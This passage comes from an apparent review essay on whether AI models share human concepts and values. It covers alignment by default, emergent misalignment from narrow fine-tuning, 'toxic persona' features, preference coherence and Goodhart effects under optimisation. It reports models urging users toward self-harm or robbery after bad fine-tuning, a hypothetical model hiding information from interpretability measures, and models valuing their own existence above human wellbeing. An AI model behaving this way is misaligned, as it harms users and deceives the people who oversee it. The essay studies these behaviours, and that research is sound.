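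Such a search is a good way to check for a particular concept, but it cannot reveal concepts that nobody thought to list. This weakness is minor under the unique-set reading but serious under the limited-stock reading, which allows that a more capable model may have useful concepts that people lack. If convergence depends on shared data and learning pressures, the search should miss the most concepts where a model's training least resembles human experience.

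People can also learn the model's concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines have different concepts and argue for inventing words that both can use. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to carry precise information. As a demonstration, they created one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

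People already had the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstration is better evidence that machines can be taught human concepts than that people can be taught a machine's. The best sign that people can learn a machine's concepts is still the chess grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero, and their gains were modest. New words would be most valuable if the number of useful abstractions is limited, because the same words would then apply to many models. If each model's concepts depend on its own training, a model might be out of use by the time people have learned the words for its concepts. Researchers could test whether people who have learned a word predict a new model's behaviour better than people who haven't.

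The remaining option is to train models to use human concepts from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model whose predictions pass through a layer of named concepts. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

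In smaller models, the performance lost by adding the concept layer stayed roughly constant as training computation grew a thousandfold. This is encouraging for human-compatibility, because if human concepts fit the task poorly, forcing predictions through them should reduce performance more as a model learns more. But the task was to predict text that is largely human-made, where human concepts are bound to help. The model also has a channel for information that the named concepts don't cover, so it never has to rely on them completely.

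Madsen and colleagues also report that their measures of interpretability improved with scale, unlike the readability of ordinary vision models. One measure is how accurately the model predicts the concept labels, which its training rewards. A model could do well on such measures without becoming easier to understand. For example, it might use small changes in the strength of the "legal language" concept to encode unrelated information. The label would still be accurate on most text, but a person who relied on it would misunderstand what the model was doing.

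How likely a model is to disguise other concepts as human ones depends on which view of convergence is right. If a capable model would use human concepts anyway, a little training pressure towards them should be enough, and disguising other concepts would bring no benefit. If the model's most useful concepts are different, stronger pressure towards human ones makes it more likely to satisfy the measure used in training while keeping the rest hidden. Developers therefore need a separate test of readability that plays no part in training. The vision models that learned from human similarity judgments through AligNet are good candidates for such a test, because researchers could give people Colin and colleagues' clicking task with features from the same models before and after that training.

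## What follows for teaching human values to AI systems

If ordinary training gives a model human concepts, developers might not have to spell out human values. They could instead train the model to act on a concept of those values it already has. Wentworth described this possibility in the 2020 post *Alignment By Default*.

### Alignment by default

The argument starts with the claim that any model that predicts people well enough must contain their values in some form, because those values affect what people do. The hard part is finding the values inside the model. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain them, for example, but nobody could use it to tell an AI system what to pursue, because the values would be spread over a vast number of particles with nothing to mark where they are.

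A molecular simulation of a forest also contains trees only implicitly, yet trained networks often represent "tree" simply, as the activity of one neuron or as a single direction. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction and real networks don't have the compute to make predictions from molecules. "Human" should be a natural abstraction for the same reason, and humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Human values evolved haphazardly, but so did trees, which networks still often represent simply. Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that many kinds of predictive system, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

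Developers would then train the system on data about what people want, such as ratings of its behaviour. These data are only a proxy for human values, because raters make mistakes and the system can fool them. If the system already has a simple representation of human values, it could score well by using it, especially if the ratings are too noisy for the system to work out how the raters behave. So the data have to be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the rating process in detail. Wentworth warned that such data may not exist.

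Wentworth put the chance that this training works at 10 to 20 per cent if the simple representation exists. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance that it exists gives 7 to 14 per cent, which Wentworth rounded to about 10. Wentworth put the chance at perhaps half that in the long term, when AI systems help to build their successors. Wentworth most expected the training to fail through deception, in the broad sense that trial and error would select systems that look as if they work.

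One reader gave a good reason for such low odds. A system that predicts people well will also have concepts of what various groups say about values, and one of these will probably fit the ratings better than the values themselves do. Wentworth agreed that this was basically the reason for the low estimate. The problem gets worse with capability, since a better predictor has a more accurate concept of its raters. Convergence on human concepts therefore makes a system more likely to have the right concept, but also more likely to have the wrong ones that best fit the ratings.

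### The things people value and the values themselves

Wentworth later distinguished the things people care about, such as trees, other people and liberty, from the values themselves. Wentworth came to think it at least 85 per cent likely that such things are natural abstractions, but was less sure about values, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

Two people can share the concept of liberty and disagree about how much safety to give up for it. They need roughly the same concept to have that argument. This is like the lemon, cherry and taxi example, where two learners had the same features but weighted them differently. The structure of the world might explain why both people have the concept of liberty, but it doesn't obviously determine how much weight either should give it. A model could learn a particular group's weights by observing that group, but developers would still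 have to choose the group.

Three separate things therefore have to go right:

- The model has the concept, in a form that training can use.
- Training attaches the model's behaviour to that concept and not to a proxy, such as what raters approve of.
- The model's concept stays close to the human one when the model searches hard for the options that score best on it.

Human-likeness scores are mainly evidence about whether the model has the concept. Most of them concern things that people might value rather than values themselves, because the odd-one-out collections consist of everyday objects. The scores are indirect evidence about attachment, because a concept should be easier to find in training if it already has a lot of weight in the model's activity. They provide very little evidence about hard searches, because they average over ordinary examples and the goal of a search is to find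 exceptional ones.

### Learning values from human-like representations

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether human-like representations make values easier to learn. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions with some moral significance, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness, and judged how similar the actions were.

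Wynn and colleagues then took similarity tables from 20 language models and gave each table to a simple learning program. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions, received a noisy version of the human rating and updated its estimates. The similarity table determined how much a rating for one action changed the estimates for others. The program learned using only 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

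The table below shows how the human-likeness of a model's similarities correlated with two results for five of the ten scales. A bad action is one that people rated below 50.

| Scale | Average rating of choices among new actions | Bad actions while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.17 |

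Using similarities that were more human-like helped the program apply what it had learned to new actions on every scale except difficulty, which is not really a value. In a control test, a table based on the length of each description was much worse for learning morality but better for learning length. The benefit of human-like representations is therefore specific to learning human judgments.

The evidence that more human-like tables make learning safer is weaker. Wynn and colleagues conclude that they do, but on four of the ten scales, including morality, the programs with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions while learning. With only 20 models, correlations this small also couldn't be statistically significant unless the analysis counted repeated runs of the same model separately.

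When Wynn and colleagues let nine chat models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, choose the actions directly, most took fewer than one immoral action on average. The correlation between human-likeness and reward fell to 0.1, probably because the models had so little room to improve. Later work has therefore focused on whether models that can judge actions as people do will act on those judgments.

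### When narrow training spreads

The most striking evidence on attachment comes from an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

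Training on insecure code affected the model's behaviour outside coding too, which suggests that the model already represented something like "behaving badly" and that strengthening this concept was easier than creating a narrow habit. If the model represented every kind of harm separately, the training should mostly have affected its code. Alignment by default relies on the same process in the opposite direction, with a little data about good behaviour strengthening a broad concept that the model already has.

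Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same spread after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a set of written examples, so this is good evidence that the model already had the broad concept.

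Wang and colleagues also looked for the concept inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into 2.1 million features and ranked these by how much they increased after the bad training. They called the feature that most strongly controlled misalignment a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The web documents most closely linked to these features contained stories of villains and domination.

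That origin suggests the concept is human-compatible, but it is weak evidence that the concept is natural. The villain is a stock character in human writing, and a model trained on that writing would learn the concept even if it were not natural. A concept of villainy also covers much less than human values do. It might stop a model from recommending robbery without helping it weigh liberty against safety.

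A model can have the right concept and not act on it, at least for honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on risky financial data raised a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then steered this model along an honesty direction they had found before the training. Its honesty score rose from 46 per cent to between 75 and 79 per cent, above its original 56 per cent, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 21 and 24 per cent. The training had changed how the model behaved without destroying its representation of honesty.

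### One direction or several

Several findings from 2026 count against a single direction for good and bad. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the bad training data in the original model's representations. After training on that data, models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to it, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions will later get misaligned answers. Misalignment therefore spreads broadly but unevenly, following a structure the model had already learned.

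Li and colleagues also compared the directions in which different kinds of training changed a model. The directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), while those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 per cent. A single direction common to all bad behaviour could not explain both effects.

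Some of the difference comes from the format of the examples. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. A direction that depends so much on format partly reflects the training data.

Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in eight open models after training on each of 13 datasets. A single overall rate of misalignment accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in these behaviours. Among pairs of trained models with identical overall rates, 68 per cent differed substantially on at least one behaviour. Bad behaviours therefore tend to rise together, but which ones rise also depends heavily on the model and the data. Susceptibility to misalignment had no clear relation to model size, so the results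 do not support the idea that larger models have a more unified concept of good and bad.

The hopeful result that misalignment can be reversed is also less secure than it first looked. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in other models, but traces most of it to differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly, so training that easily takes hold of a broad concept can evidently be undone just as easily.

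### Whether preferences converge

If human values were natural abstractions that models adopt by default in training, larger models should come to share the same preferences, and these should match people's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They counted how often a model preferred A to B and B to C but C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time.

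Larger models' preferences also became more alike, but some models' choices implied that they valued their own existence above human wellbeing. Models can therefore converge on preferences that are incompatible with human values, and shared training data could produce this convergence.

Later studies support the trend towards coherence. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. This matters because what models say they prefer often differs from what they do, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Many models preferred technical work over real estate, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. These preferences look more like habits of AI assistants than human values. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), the values of successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models also formed tighter clusters,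 but alignment training moved the clusters in different directions.

Models also agree on questions that have many equally good answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put such questions to 105 models, and when it asked for a tree, 95 per cent of the answers were "oak". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories, and the models that conformed most were heavily trained assistants from the major companies. No fact about the world makes "oak" the right tree to name, so shared preferences among these models are poor evidence that the preferences are natural.

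Direct comparisons with people give a mixed picture. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The distance from human preferences fell with model size $S$ as

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

so a model ten times as large was about 20 per cent closer to people, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explained only half of the variation. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic effect of size in three families of models.

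Models rank outcomes more consistently than they weigh them against each other. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), asking for a news article instead of a video script can change the rate at which a model trades one outcome for another by a large factor, although its overall ranking of 50 outcomes stays mostly the same. This is a problem for anyone hoping to read a fixed set of values from a model, because most hard choices involve trade-offs.

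### Near-agreement under optimisation

Kulveit warns in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* that even if a model acts on an idea of goodness that matches the human one almost everywhere, the two could still diverge under strong optimisation. Whether they do depends on how the model's errors are distributed.

Let $V$ be the true value of an option and $U$ the model's score for it, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If both are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the expected true value of an option with score $u$ is

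$$E[V \mid U = u] = 0.9\,u$$

The highest of a million scores is about 4.9 on average, so choosing the top-scoring option yields about 4.4 standard deviations of true value, compared with 4.9 for a perfect judge. With a billion options, the figures are 5.5 and 6.1. In this case, a search of any size achieves nine-tenths of the possible gain, so near-agreement is good enough.

Now suppose the score is exactly right for all but one of a million options, and overrates that one by 100 standard deviations. The correlation across all the options is about 0.995, much higher than before. But the search always picks the overrated option, and its true value is zero on average, the same as for an option chosen at random.

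This is an extreme version of a heavy-tailed error, one whose very large values are much less rare than in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens in general when the score is the true value plus an independent error $X$. If the error's tail is heavy, and heavy enough compared with that of the true value, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

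As the threshold $t$ rises, the options that pass it become no better than average, because an enormous score is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from an option that is really that good. But if the errors have a light enough tail, as normal errors do, and there is no upper limit to how good an option can be, the expected true value of the options that pass grows without limit.

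Developers usually try to prevent such failures by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour, but this penalty may not help against heavy-tailed errors. If 1 per cent of a model's outputs had scores that were 1,000 too high, its average score would rise by 10. With larger errors, fewer such outputs would give the same increase, and the penalty would shrink towards zero. Kwa and colleagues proved that such behaviour is possible, but not that training will produce it.

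They also examined two small reward models, networks that score text as human raters would. The scores looked roughly normal on samples of ordinary model output, and a targeted search for high-scoring text found no score high enough to outweigh the penalty. This is some evidence for the light-tailed case, but a one-in-a-million error would be absent from 16,000 samples more than 98 per cent of the time, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

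Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on the true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the score is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones, which lie within one standard deviation of the average. Although the noise is normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, the top score among a million options almost certainly belongs to a middling one. As the number of options grows, the winner's true value tends to one standard deviation, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues say, but in both cases it stops growing. They think real errors probably depend on true value, because earlier experiments with reward models found that true performance eventually fell as optimisation continued.

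The evidence therefore points to a case between the two theorems. A model that uses a nearly right concept to choose the best of a few dozen answers probably keeps most of the gain. Searching much harder probably loses a growing share of it, even if the errors look normal in ordinary samples. The model could lose nearly all of the gain if its search can reach rare errors, as searches for adversarial images do in image classifiers. Measuring a model's agreement with people on random examples cannot show where that loss begins. Developers would have to ask people to judge the options the model selects, and repeat this as they make it search harder.
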